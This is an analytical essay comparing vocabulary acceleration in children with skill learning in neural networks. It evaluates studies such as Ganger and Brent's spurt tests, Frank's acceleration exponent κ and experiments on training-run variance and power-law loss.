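In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a domino effect, in which a network starts to learn one skill rapidly just as it finishes learning another. This can happen even when the earlier skill doesn't directly help with the later one. They trained a small network on two unrelated tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long that its frequency might suggest, and most of its progress came after the network had learned the common task.

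Liu and colleagues explain this as tasks competing to change the network's parameters. While the common task's errors are large, it largely determines which way each parameter moves. Once those errors have nearly disappeared, the rarer task largely determines the direction.

They turned this idea into a simple equation. Let p be how common a task is and u the part of it that the network has yet to learn, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. Then:

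speed of learning a task ∝ (p × u) ÷ (the sum of p × u over all tasks + waste)

"Waste" stands for changes that help none of the tasks. Suppose there is no waste and two tasks make up 90% and 10% of the data. The rarer task gets a tenth of the useful changes at first and nearly all of them later. Learning on the rarer task therefore speeds up about tenfold, even though nothing the network learned from the common task helps with it.

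The size of the effect depends on the training method. In a simplified model, it was strong when every parameter moved by the same amount at each step, so that tasks could conflict only over the direction of movement. With the most basic method, in which larger errors cause larger movements, neither task delayed the other, and the time needed to learn the rarer one grew roughly in proportion to its rarity. Even where the effect occurred, it was clear only for the first few skills and when some tasks were far more common than others, while later skills improved more smoothly.

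Van Geert describes something similar in children, with time and effort moving from words to grammar and back. But this kind of competition can't explain why the growth of a child's total vocabulary speeds up. If there is no waste in Liu and colleagues' equation, the speeds at which all the skills are learned always add up to the same number. One skill can speed up only because another has stopped using its share, so total learning follows a straight line. With some waste, total learning slows down as fewer skills remain to be learned.

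The same researchers also found domino effects when one task depended on another. We therefore can't tell from timing alone whether the first skill helped with the second or only stopped interfering with it.

### Can leverage create acceleration?

Mitchell and McMurray (2009) make the main objection to leverage in *On Leveraged Learning in Lexical Acquisition and Its Relationship to Acceleration*. They accept that known words may help children learn new ones, but argue that this isn't why vocabulary growth speeds up. They compared a simple model of leveraged learning with the same model without leverage. Leverage could change when vocabulary growth accelerated and the shape of the curve, but it could not produce acceleration where there had been none.

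This seems odd, because help from a growing vocabulary ought to mount up. A small extension of McMurray's accumulator makes the result easier to understand. Suppose the words are spread evenly by difficulty, so that a child without leverage learns one a day. Now let each learned word save half a day on every word that remains. After L words, the child is L/2 days ahead of schedule, so by day t:

L = t + L/2, which gives L = 2t

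The child learns two words a day instead of one, but the rate stays constant because each new word helps the child learn the rest by the same amount.

The same reasoning applies to other distributions of difficulty. If each learned word saves c days and there are d words per day of difficulty at the point the child has reached, the learning rate is d ÷ (1 − c × d). This rate rises only when d rises, so learning accelerates only if there are already more words at higher levels of difficulty. The formula holds while c × d is less than 1. Once c × d reaches 1, each learned word brings at least one more within immediate reach, and the child learns a run of words at once. This leverage could therefore turn a gradual acceleration into a jump.

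The argument depends heavily on the assumption that each word gives a one-off saving. Suppose instead that every known word permanently adds 1% of the child's original speed. The words are still evenly spread by difficulty, but the results are very different:

| Day | No leverage | One-off saving of half a day per word | Permanent 1% speed-up per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 words | 100 words | 65 words |
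| 100 | 100 words | 200 words | 172 words |
| 150 | 150 words | 300 words | 348 words |
| 200 | 200 words | 400 words | 639 words |

In the last column, learning accelerates only because of leverage. Mitchell and McMurray's conclusion therefore can't apply to every form of leverage, although it is right for help that works like a one-time reduction in the work required.

What children have already learned probably gives them both one-off and lasting help with new words. Children tend to assume that a new name refers to something they can't yet name, so knowing "fork" rules out one possible meaning of "spoon", which is close to a one-off benefit. The shape bias is more like a permanent speed-up, because a child who has it needs fewer examples of each later object name. But the speed-up largely stops growing once the child reliably attends to shape, because learning another shape-based noun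 then hardly strengthens the bias.

Known words also keep speeding up learning in van Geert's equation, because it multiplies the gain at each step by L. He considered a version without this multiplication, in which learning depends only on how much remains to be learned. With the numbers used for Keren, she would learn about 114 new words in the first week under that version and fewer each week after. The effect of known words produces the slow start and the rapid rise, so Mitchell and McMurray's result doesn't extend to van Geert's coupled growth.

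However, van Geert assumed what the objection questions. He defined growth as a process that drives itself, and excluded any increase added from outside. An equation built on that definition produces accelerating growth as long as the total is well below its ceiling, so the acceleration is not evidence that knowing some words helps children learn others. The training study by Smith and colleagues is much better evidence, because it didn't assume any growth curve.

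Mitchell and McMurray also applied their model to words whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and again found that leverage didn't create acceleration. This strengthens Mayor and Plunkett's case that word frequencies alone can't explain the speed-up. Mayor and Plunkett's own solution avoids the objection because their learner improves in a lasting way, getting more from every later hearing of a word. But they didn't say that known words cause this improvement, and a maturing brain could have the same effect.

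A vocabulary count can't distinguish these possibilities, because a suitable spread of word difficulties can produce any of the curves in the table without leverage. Frank's measurements of how much children gain from each additional word of input come closer, but separating leverage from maturation would still require an experiment. One could teach some children words that should help with a later set, teach other children of the same age equally difficult words that should not help, and compare how many examples each group needs to learn the later set.

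## Do individual children and individual training runs jump?

Of the four explanations, only the stage-change view requires individual learners to speed up abruptly. Finding that most children never do would seriously weaken the naming insight and similar proposals, but hardly affect McMurray's or van Geert's explanations. Finding that most children do would be less decisive, because their equations also produce an inflection point in the learning rate.

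### Ganger and Brent's two curves

Ganger and Brent wanted to know whether a child moves from a slow stage to a fast one or just keeps getting faster. Rate criteria and graphs of the running total can't show this, so they compared two curves for each child:

1. They plotted the child's learning rate, in new words per day, against the number of words the child already said. They used vocabulary size instead of age because the spurt is supposed to come at about 50 words, which children reach at different ages.
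2. They smoothed the rate. For each point, they took the nine words centred on it and divided nine by the number of days the child took to learn them. This evens out one-day bursts, while a lasting change should still show.
3. They fitted a logistic curve, which represents a spurt: rate = a ÷ (1 + e^(−b(x − c))). Here x is the number of words known, a is the rate after the transition, b is how steep the transition is, and c is the inflection point.
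4. They fitted a quadratic curve, which represents no spurt: rate = ax² + bx + c. This curve can rise ever faster, level off or run straight, but it has no inflection point. Like the logistic curve, it has three adjustable numbers.
5. They calculated a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the child's data are under the logistic curve than under the quadratic. The formula is (typical error of the quadratic ÷ typical error of the logistic)^n, where n is the number of data points.

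A child counted as having a spurt if the ratio was at least 100 to 1 and the inflection point fell between 20 and 90 words. With 80 data points, the ratio reaches 100 to 1 if the quadratic's typical error is just 6% larger.

In the main analysis, nine of the 20 children had an inflection point in the right range. The logistic curve fitted better for six of them, but only four reached 100 to 1. Ganger and Brent then repeated the test on nouns alone, on children who had learned at least 150 words, and on two older sets of diaries.

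| Data | Children | Spurts | Borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twins, first 90 words | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Twins, nouns only | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Twins, first 150 words | 18 | 3 | 2 |
| Goldfield and Reznick's children | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Dromi's daughter Keren | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three analyses of twins overlap, so Ganger and Brent counted only the first in their total. By that count, 5 of 38 children (13%) had a spurt, or 7 (18%) if the borderline cases are included.

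The extra analyses answer some objections. Spurts were no more common when the researchers counted only nouns, as they should have been if spurts involved mainly nouns. Mervis and Bertrand had argued that some children have a late spurt, but the test on larger vocabularies found none after 91 words. Parents of twins have less time to name things with each child and might confuse the two children's words, but spurts were even rarer among Goldfield and Reznick's children, who were not twins. Goldfield and Reznick themselves had counted 13 spurts in 18 children.

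### What a failed test means

Ganger and Brent conclude that most children do not have a spurt, but their evidence better supports the weaker claim that most children showed no clear sign of one. In Keren's diary, for example, the logistic curve explained 73.2% of the variation in her learning rate and the quadratic explained 72.4%, a difference too small to favour either.

Some of the curve fitting also seems to have failed. For seven of the 20 children in the main analysis, the fitted logistic curve explained none of the variation. A logistic curve can bend gently enough to follow most steady rises, so the software probably stopped before finding the best fit. One of the seven is the child whose record, slightly edited, is the paper's example of a logistic curve, with a transition at 45 words. Better fits might not have changed the conclusions about these children, but the failed fits are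 not evidence against a spurt.

The result for Goldfield and Reznick's children is even weaker, because their data give only one learning rate for every two and a half weeks, which leaves a few points per child. With six points, the quadratic's typical error would have to be more than twice the logistic's for the ratio to reach 100 to 1 in the logistic's favor. For one child, the logistic curve left 1.2% of the variation unexplained and the quadratic left 2.5%, but the ratio was still below 10 to 1.

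But the smoothing made the test easier to pass. Neighbouring points share most of their nine words, so 80 points contain much less information than 80 independent measurements. The formula treats them as independent and so exaggerates the ratio.

The 13% figure is therefore rough. But the textbook speeds given earlier imply at least a tenfold change between the two stages. If most children went through a change close to that size, daily diaries should have shown it easily.

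### Several spurts in the same diaries

In *A Fresh Look at Vocabulary Spurts*, Dandurand and Shultz (2011) objected that Ganger and Brent had tried only two curves and allowed each child at most one spurt. They also doubted that comparing the two curves could always identify a spurt, since the steep part of a quadratic can look like one.

They reanalysed the same 20 diaries with a program that searches for peaks in the learning rate. The program draws a smooth curve through the child's running total of words, calculates the curve's slope at every moment, and finds each peak in the slope. It then draws a straight line between the low points on either side of each peak. A peak counts as a spurt if any part of its line falls outside the 95% confidence band around the slope.

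By this method, all 20 children had at least one spurt and 17 had more than one, with an average of 3.0 and a maximum of six. The count depends on how much the program smooths the data. These results came from very heavy smoothing. With less smoothing, the average rose to 6.5 and one child had 15 spurts.

The program counts a spurt only if the rate falls again after its peak, so by design it does not count a shift from a steady slow rate to a steady fast one. Stage theories describe that lasting shift, and Ganger and Brent looked for it. A child can therefore have several spurts by one method and none by the other.

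Some of the peaks may also come from gaps in the diaries. Dandurand and Shultz treated any missing day as a day without new words, so a gap followed by catch-up entries would look like a plateau and then a spurt. Ganger and Brent had filled such gaps with the average of the surrounding days. Dandurand and Shultz also accept that illness, mood or a passing event could cause a real burst, and that no statistical method can separate such bursts from changes in the child's abilities.

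If the peaks are real, they still don't help the stage-change view much. A child can hardly discover three times that things have names.

### How an average hides individual jumps

Dandurand and Shultz also averaged the vocabularies of all 20 children. The average curve had only two spurts, and they bore very little relation to any individual child's. The same problem affects all research based on group norms.

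Moore and ten Bosch used such norms to argue against the spurt. They fitted an S-shaped Gompertz curve with a final vocabulary of 40,000 words to the American checklist data described earlier. This single curve matched the early data well. On this curve, children add about 60 spoken words a month at 25 months and about 700 a month at the peak, around age five, with no separate spurt before then.

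The peak at age five depends heavily on assumptions, because the checklist data stop at 30 months. Moore and ten Bosch assumed that an average child knows about 14,000 words at five and 40,000 at 16. They preferred the Gompertz curve to a logistic one partly because a logistic curve fitted to the same early data would have implied that five-year-olds have an adult vocabulary.

The more basic difficulty is that the norms describe a population. Suppose five children each learn 10 words a month until their rate suddenly jumps to 40, and each child jumps at a different age.

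| Age in months | Child A | Child B | Child C | Child D | Child E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| 17 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 22 |
| 18 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 28 |
| 19 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 34 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The average learning rate rises by six words a month at every step, although each child only ever learns 10 or 40 words a month. The averages would be exactly the same if all five children had sped up gradually, by six words a month each month. To recover the jump, a researcher would have to follow the same children over time and line up their records by the month in which each child jumped.

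Moore and ten Bosch's smooth curve is therefore good evidence against a large jump that most children make at the same age. It can't rule out jumps at different ages, and ordinary children differ by nearly a year, so any jumps could easily be spread out.

### Why 13% and 76% can both be right

In *Testing theories of the vocabulary spurt with monolingual and bilingual infants*, Gómez Díaz and colleagues (2024) followed 45 infants between 16 and 30 months old who were learning English, French or both. They measured each infant's spoken vocabulary about 14 times on average, for a total of 617 measurements. They found a spurt in 76% of the infants, nearly six times the share Ganger and Brent found.

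Ganger and Brent fitted a logistic curve to the rate of learning, while Gómez Díaz and colleagues fitted one to vocabulary size. Van Geert's growth equation produces a logistic, S-shaped curve of vocabulary size without any switch between stages.

The mathematics makes the difference very clear. If a child's total, L, follows a logistic curve over time, the learning rate at any moment is

r × L × (1 − L/K) = rL − (r/K)L²

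where r is the growth rate and K is the level at which growth stops. Plotted against L, this is a quadratic, which is the curve that Ganger and Brent used to represent the absence of a spurt. With r at 0.5 a month and K at 600, for example, a child learns 23 words a month on reaching 50 words, 75 a month at 300 words and 42 a month at 500. Gómez Díaz and colleagues' curve would fit this child perfectly, and Ganger and Brent's test would find no spurt.

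The 76% also includes any infant with a spurt on at least one measure of vocabulary. Gómez Díaz and colleagues measured each language separately, the total number of words in both, and the number of concepts the infant had a word for in either language. Having several measures gave bilingual infants more chances to show a spurt.

So the 76% figure means that most infants had a period of rapid growth, while the 13% figure means that few showed the clear switch from one learning rate to another that the stage-change view requires. *Parental Report via a Mobile App*, the protocol for the StarWords study, adopts a definition similar to Ganger and Brent's and predicts that only a minority of both monolingual and bilingual children will have a spurt.

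Gómez Díaz and colleagues also found evidence about what causes rapid growth. Infants who heard more of a language had earlier spurts in it, and bilingual infants were less likely to have a spurt in their weaker language. When the researchers combined the two languages, monolingual infants and those who mostly heard one language had earlier and steeper spurts than infants who heard both about equally.

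A naming insight should help a bilingual child with both languages at once, whereas accumulated experience should affect each language according to how much of it the child hears. Gómez Díaz and colleagues conclude that their results fit accumulator models better than theories of cognitive change. A defender of the insight theory could reply that children who have had the insight still need to hear words to learn them, so exposure would matter either way.

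### Identical training runs that succeed or fail

Researchers can repeat the training of a small network many times to see how often a jump occurs, which is impossible with a child's development. In the addition experiment described earlier, Zhao and colleagues trained networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Some runs succeeded and others failed, even though they differed only in their random seeds.

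This split can make an ability seem to jump at a certain model size even if the odds of success change gradually. As Zhao and colleagues made the networks wider or deeper, the share of successful runs and the accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually. But someone who trains one network at each size will usually see the most common outcome, which switches from failure to success once successes outnumber failures.

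For example, suppose failed runs score 0% and successful runs score 90%. If 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% succeed at the next, the average score rises from 36% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%.

One change with size was still abrupt, which was the first appearance of highly successful runs. They appeared at three layers when Zhao and colleagues varied the number of layers, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied the number of heads. Both sizes were well below those at which success became the usual result. A laboratory that trains only one model at each size could therefore overestimate how large a model must be to learn a skill.

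Changes in the odds that a training run succeeds can even make larger networks look worse. In a counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose as networks got wider. The successful runs improved with width throughout, and the average fell only because fewer runs succeeded.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used a shortcut. They took a public model, Qwen2.5, with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers. Then they trained it further on news articles mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. They made 80 versions for each mixture:

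- When exam questions made up 5% of the text, most versions scored close to zero.
- At 10%, the versions split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or more. Random guessing gives 25%.
- Above 20%, every version scored at about the level of guessing or better.

A version of Qwen2.5 with three times as many parameters scored roughly at chance or better every time, even at 10%. The smaller model's split at 10% also appeared in a continuous measure of error, and a single-peaked distribution would be very unlikely to produce it (p < 0.001).

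However, the two groups differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer with one of the listed options. This is a fairly minor skill, and the original model had it before the researchers scrambled its last layers. The experiment is therefore only modest evidence about how large models gain difficult abilities.

A grammar experiment comes closer to what stage theories describe, because its two groups followed different rules. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples were consistent with two rules, one that moves the main auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule correctly produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", and the second produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?".

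Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% on sentences like this, so they did not apply either rule consistently. Most six-layer runs scored 100% and some scored 0%, so the larger networks had settled on a rule, but chance partly determined which one.

In all these experiments, Zhao and colleagues compared models at the end of training, so the two separate groups of finished models don't show that any single run improved suddenly. Evidence of sudden improvement within a run comes from checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues, for example, used them to watch a Pythia model learn to copy within a very short interval.

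### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth loss

Baherwani and colleagues chose a few abilities in advance and watched for them. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, searched for sudden changes without choosing skills in advance. They suspected that many such changes disappear when combined in the total loss, as the five children's jumps do when combined in the table above.

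Training changes all of a model's parameters at once, so we can picture the model as a point moving through a space with millions of dimensions. The method has three steps:

1. At successive checkpoints, find the directions in this space along which the slope of the loss changes most sharply.
2. For each token, estimate how much its loss changed because the model moved in each of these directions. This is roughly the slope of the loss in that direction multiplied by the distance moved, with a correction for curvature.
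3. Add up these changes over the course of training, and group together the tokens whose curves have a similar shape.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a network with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Its total loss had levelled off by about step 1,000 of 10,000. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, they could largely separate the digit positions, such as tens and hundreds, but they couldn't isolate the skill of carrying a 1, because at most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry. With the new method, 97% of the tokens in one group did.

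They defined a hidden breakthrough as one that starts, on average, after the total loss has levelled off. By this definition, 35.5% of the groups found with the new method had a hidden breakthrough, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

They then applied the method to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. In one group, for example, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The researchers used software to suggest the descriptions and refined them by hand.

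The results suggest that many changes during training are not visible in the total loss. The results are weaker evidence that abilities appear suddenly, because the researchers dated each breakthrough to the point where a curve's slope changed most, and even a gently bending curve has such a point. The 35.5% figure therefore shows when the groups changed, but not how abruptly.

Movement in other directions can also offset a sudden gain in one. The ordinary loss on the tokens in these groups often stayed smooth, so the model did not suddenly get better at predicting them. For each direction, the researchers also removed every token whose loss rose along it, about half of all tokens. They tested only small models because the method requires frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation.

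Something similar could happen in children. Ganger and Brent suggest that steady vocabulary growth may force a child to reorganise how they store words. A child who knows only one word beginning with "m" can use "muh" for "mommy". After learning "milk" and "more", the child must store the sounds more precisely to tell the words apart. This reorganisation might be sudden without changing the rate of learning, and Ganger and Brent add that it may be necessary just to maintain that rate. A smooth vocabulary curve is therefore evidence against a sudden change in learning speed, but not against every sudden change in the child.

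### Signs of a true discontinuity

A steep curve can still be continuous, so steepness alone isn't enough to identify a jump. In 1992, Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar introduced developmental psychologists to stricter tests from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how gradual changes in conditions can cause sudden changes in behaviour.

The simplest model that they use, which van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, apply to children's understanding of quantity, is

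x³ − ax − b = 0

Here x is the behaviour, and a and b are conditions that change gradually. If a is zero or negative, x never jumps. But if a is 3 and b rises slowly from −3, x rises slowly at first. When b reaches 2, the state x was following disappears, and x jumps from −1 to 2. If b then falls back below 2, x stays high until b reaches −2, and then x drops from 1 to −2.

Visser and Speekenbrink (2014), in *It's a Catastrophe!*, explain how to test for three signs of such a system:

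- **Two peaks:** most results belong to one of two types of behaviour, with few in between.
- **Divergence:** the two types move further apart as one of the conditions changes. In the equation, this happens as a increases.
- **Hysteresis:** the switch in one direction happens at a different point from the switch back.

Scores had two peaks in a test that asked 779 people which way a balance scale would tip. 202 people got all four questions wrong, 449 got all four right, and only 128 fell in between. A model with two types of people fitted these scores much better than one in which ability rose smoothly with age.

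Their example of hysteresis comes from one participant who had to decide whether strings of letters were words. The experimenters gradually shifted the reward between speed and accuracy. The participant switched from fast guessing to careful answers when accuracy counted for about 46% of the reward, but returned to guessing only when that share fell to about 21%.

Researchers have applied these tests very unevenly to the two kinds of learner in this debate.

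| Sign | Studies of children's vocabulary described above | Studies of neural networks described above |
|---|---|---|
| Two peaks | Not tested | Found across seeds, including with continuous scores |
| Divergence | Not tested formally | Not tested formally, but two groups appear as networks grow |
| Hysteresis | Not tested | Not tested |

Ganger and Brent looked for an inflection point, which is not on this list and is a weaker sign, because a smooth curve can have one. Researchers could use existing diaries to test for two peaks, for example by comparing many children's learning rates when each child knows 50 words. If children switch between a slow stage and a fast one, most should be clearly slow or clearly fast, with few in between. Visser and Speekenbrink point out that two peaks would still not be enough to show that children switch, because they can also appear when people differ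 for lasting reasons and nobody switches.

Hysteresis is stronger evidence, but testing for it means reversing the conditions. For vocabulary, that might mean reducing the language a child hears, which would be unethical. The test would be fairly easy with a network. Zhao and colleagues trained separate versions of Qwen2.5 on each mixture of news and exam questions. A researcher could instead train one version, raising the share of exam questions in small steps until it learned to answer them, then lowering the share to see when it lost the skill.

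In *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar applied such tests, which are based on catastrophe theory, to a network that learned balance-scale problems. But catastrophe theory describes systems that have settled into a stable state, and a network in the middle of training has not. An experimenter would have to wait at each step until the network's scores stopped changing. Otherwise the skill might persist only because the network was slow to forget it, which would look like hysteresis.

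## Do children and language models learn more from each new word of input?

A diary shows how many words a child gained each week, but not how much speech she heard. If her vocabulary starts growing faster, she may be learning more from each sentence, or she may be learning the same amount from each one and reaching the threshold for many words at about the same time, as in McMurray's simulation. To tell these apart, a researcher has to compare word learning with the amount of language heard.

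In August 2026, Frank concluded that children learn more and more from each additional word of input, while language models do not. He thinks this could help explain why models need so many more words than children do.

The result for language models is solid, at least for ordinary training on text. Children probably do become better learners, but Frank's main statistic is weaker evidence for this than it seems.

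### An accumulator that can speed up

Frank begins with a common picture of accumulation. Each word is a bucket, a drop falls in every time the child hears the word, and the child learns the word when the bucket is full. One equation gives the probability P that a particular child says a particular word:

P = e^(θ − δ) ÷ (1 + e^(θ − δ))

Here θ is the child's ability and δ is the word's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. A second equation describes how ability grows:

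θ = ξ + κ × ln(t/18) + ln(365)

In this equation, t is the child's age in months, ξ is how efficiently the child learns, 365 is roughly the number of hours a toddler is awake each month, and κ is the acceleration exponent.

Together, the equations make the odds of saying a word (the chance that the child says it divided by the chance that she doesn't) proportional to t^κ. If κ is 1, the odds double when the child's age doubles, and the model is a pure accumulator. If κ is higher, the child learns more from later input than from the same amount of earlier input. In *A Computational Model Associating Learning Process, Word Attributes, and Age of Acquisition*, Hidaka (2013) had already proposed a learning rate that changes over time, with an exponent that Frank says is equivalent to κ.

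A child might have a 10% chance of saying a particular word at 18 months. By 24 months, that chance would be 13% if the exponent κ is 1 and 78% if κ is 12.

Age can stand in for the amount of speech a child has heard only if children hear about the same amount each month. Recordings from four earlier studies support this assumption, since the number of words adults said per hour hardly changed as children got older. Frank estimates the rate at about 1,500 words an hour, or 560,000 a month.

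### Repeated checklists from 1,841 children

Frank fitted the model to five collections of CDI checklists in three languages. Every child was between 8 and 36 months old and had at least three checklists.

| Data set | Children | Average κ |
|---|---|---|
| English (Thal) | 639 | 11.5 |
| English (Smith) | 152 | 12.9 |
| English (Marchman) | 162 | 10.6 |
| Norwegian | 792 | 13.3 |
| Japanese | 96 | 11.6 |

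The model fitted best when both efficiency and acceleration could differ between children, and the estimated κ was above 1 for 99.5% of them. With κ fixed at 1, the model could not reproduce the narrow range of ages at which children learn these words. It predicted ages from 5 to 254 months, which would mean learning some toddler words at age 21. The accelerating model predicted ages from 14 to 35 months.

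The estimates did not seem to depend on which words the checklist's designers had chosen. They stayed about the same when Frank kept only the words of medium difficulty, only the easier half, or only the harder half.

One checklist per child can't reveal acceleration, however many children are sampled. Suppose one child has a κ of 12 and another has a κ of 8, but the second child's ξ is higher by 1.15, which offsets the difference at 24 months. A checklist at that age would give the same result for both. Yet at 18 months, the second child's odds of saying any given word were about three times the first child's, and by 30 months the first child's odds will be about 2.4 times the second's.

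Even repeated checklists give a poor estimate of any one child's acceleration. Frank used some of the earlier checklists from 371 Norwegian children, each with at least six, to predict the last one, three months later. He compared a model that gave each child its own κ with one that gave all the children the same κ, and then compared the shared-κ model with one that fixed κ at 1. The score in the table is the average difference between the log probabilities that the two models gave to a child's actual checklist, and it is negative when the individual κ did worse.

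| Earlier checklists used | Score of individual κ against shared κ | Children better predicted by an individual κ | Children better predicted by a shared κ than by a κ of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −32.4 | 39% | 84% |
| 3 | −5.3 | 49% | 88% |
| 4 | −0.3 | 48% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.0 | 51% | 92% |

With only two checklists, any error by the parent looks like real growth or real delay in the child's individual slope. Individual slopes predicted as well as the shared slope only when there were five checklists. Including a shared κ improved the predictions at every stage, so the steep average growth helped forecast a child's vocabulary at an age for which the model did not yet have that child's data.

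### What a κ of 12 means

Taken literally, a κ of 12 means that a month of speech at age two adds about 2,000 times as much evidence as a month at age one. This is hard to believe, and κ can be interpreted another way.

κ measures how sharply a child's chance of saying a word rises with experience, and bigger drops are not the only thing that can make it rise sharply. If κ is 1, a word that a child has a 10% chance of saying at 12 months does not reach 90% until she is 81 years old, because the odds have to grow 81-fold. No supporter of accumulation expects this. In McMurray's simulation, a word goes from unknown to known in a single step, which is as sharp as a rise can be, although every step adds one point.

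A less extreme example has the same problem. Suppose a child starts saying a word after hearing it 50 times, and each hearing counts equally. She hears it at random moments but at a steady average rate. At the age when children like her have heard it 40 times on average, there is a 7% chance that she has reached 50. At one and a half times that age, the average is 60 and the chance is 92%. Fitting Frank's formula to these two points gives a κ of about 12, even though the child never became a better learner.

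So κ combines improvement in the learner with the sharpness of the step from hearing a word to saying it. Checklist data can't separate the two, because an accumulator with κ fixed at 1 and one adjustable sharpness for all words is algebraically the same as Frank's model with a shared κ. Frank comes close to this point when he lets the sharpness vary from word to word and notes that this can change the scale of κ, so the new estimates aren't directly comparable with the old ones.

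Frank's estimates of how often children hear each word are better evidence of acceleration. For each word, he calculated how many times an average child had heard it by the age when half of children say it. Children needed to hear later-learned words far fewer times. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, Frank writes, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Among nouns, the decline was about seven times as steep as the pure accumulator predicted.

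This evidence depends on when children learn words, not on how sharply their chances of knowing a word rise. If every hearing always counted the same, the words that need the most hearings should come later, other things being equal, but they tended to come earlier. However, a child who hears a word fifty times in one day may learn little more about it than if she had heard it five times. Common words would then seem to need many hearings even if she never got better at learning. Frank also acknowledges that his analysis is purely statistical, and nobody changed what the children heard or knew. The checklists rely on parents' reports of speech, so better control of the mouth would raise κ too.

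### Four-year-olds who are new to English

Studying children who start a language late is another way to test whether the learner improves. *Disentangling the effects of cognitive development and linguistic expertise* (Snedeker, Geren and Shafto, 2012) followed children adopted by American families from China and Slavic-speaking countries. Nine arrived as preschoolers, at an average age of four, and fourteen as infants, at about one. Most rarely or never heard their birth language afterwards. Parents filled in the English checklist for about a year, and the researchers lined up the records from the point where each child said roughly 20 English words.

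The preschoolers learned about 85 words a month at first, compared with 23 for the infants. The infants then sped up, while the preschoolers slowed slightly. Snedeker and colleagues argue that this fits McMurray's explanation poorly. If infants start slowly because they haven't yet heard each word often enough, four-year-olds who are new to English should start slowly too.

The order of learning was much the same in both groups. Both began with single words, mostly nouns and social words such as "bye-bye", and first combined words when they knew about 80. Verbs became more common later. Four-year-olds presumably understand what an action is, so when verbs become more common seems to depend on how much English a child knows. The speed of learning seems to depend on the child's other knowledge and abilities.

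The preschoolers had two advantages whose effects the study can't separate. Their brains were more mature, and most could already speak their birth language in sentences of four or five words. Perhaps they needed only new labels for ideas they had already put into words. The checklist may also have caused their later slowdown, since it had few words left that they didn't know. Nine children is also a small sample. But this evidence for a better learner doesn't depend on κ, and the difference in speed is large.

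Frank proposes both kinds of cause for the acceleration in ordinary children. Memory and processing speed develop over the first three years, and children learn how to learn, for example by using familiar words to work out new ones. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* gives the first explanation only partial support. Children who recognised words faster overall tended to gain vocabulary faster, but improvement in recognition was not specifically tied to vocabulary growth.

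### The checklist words in language models

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) assigned each word an age of acquisition in a language model. They trained models of four designs on books and Wikipedia articles, and tested them on 611 words from the children's checklist about 200 times during training. For each word, they measured the model's average error when predicting it in new sentences. The error usually followed an S-shaped curve. They counted a word as acquired when the error fell halfway from the level of random guessing to the lowest level the model reached.

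The models learned words in a very different order from children. Word frequency alone explained more than 90% of the variation in when models acquired words, but only about 1% in children. The models' first words included "a", "and" and "for", while children's included "ball", "dog" and "yum". "Yum" was among the last words the models acquired. Part of the difference arose because the models and children were exposed to different language, but children also see, touch and want the things people talk about.

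Frank used the steepness of these curves to calculate κ for language models. The models described earlier, which he trained on increasing amounts of speech to children, were 180 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters each, ten for each of 18 amounts of text. Across 609 checklist words, the median κ was 1.16, and half of the words had values between 0.93 and 1.46. κ was also near 1 for checkpoints within single training runs and for Chang and Bergen's four model designs.

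The formulas for children and models differed slightly, so Frank also applied the models' formula to the children, using the share who did not yet say each word at each age. The median κ was then between 6.3 and 10.2, depending on the data set. Averaging over children who learn a word at different ages flattens the curve, and correcting for this brought the values back to between 10.4 and 13.8.

But even with the same formula, a checklist records only whether a child says a word, while a model's error is continuous and can fall a long way before the model would use the word properly. If researchers counted a GPT-2 model as knowing a word only once its error fell below a cut-off, the number of models that knew the word might rise from none out of ten to all ten after a small increase in text. That would give a κ far above 1. Frank has released the models, so this would be fairly easy to check.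 Until someone does, the gap between 1.16 and 12 is not a reliable measure of how differently children and models learn.

### Why a power law gives a constant return

The conclusion that language models don't accelerate has better support than the comparison of κ, because it also follows from how their loss falls. Frank found that the GPT-2 models' average loss on the checklist words closely followed a power law:

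L = E + B × D^(−β)

L is the loss and D is the number of words of training text. E is the floor, the part of the loss that no amount of text would remove. B and β are constants. The part of the loss that training can still remove is therefore

L − E = B × D^(−β).

To find the return on more text, we ask how fast the loss falls as ln D rises, which treats each doubling of the data as an equal step. Differentiating gives

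−dL/d(ln D) = β × B × D^(−β) = β × (L − E).

Dividing by the removable loss, L − E, leaves β, so the proportional return is the same whether the model has seen a million words or a billion, as long as the power law holds. Frank estimates β at 0.32, with a floor, E, of 2.94 and a B of 312. Each doubling of the text removes 1 − 2^(−0.32), or about 20%, of the remaining removable loss.

| Words of training text | Removable loss left | Share removed by the next doubling | Loss removed per extra million words |
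|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 3.30 | 20% | 0.44 |
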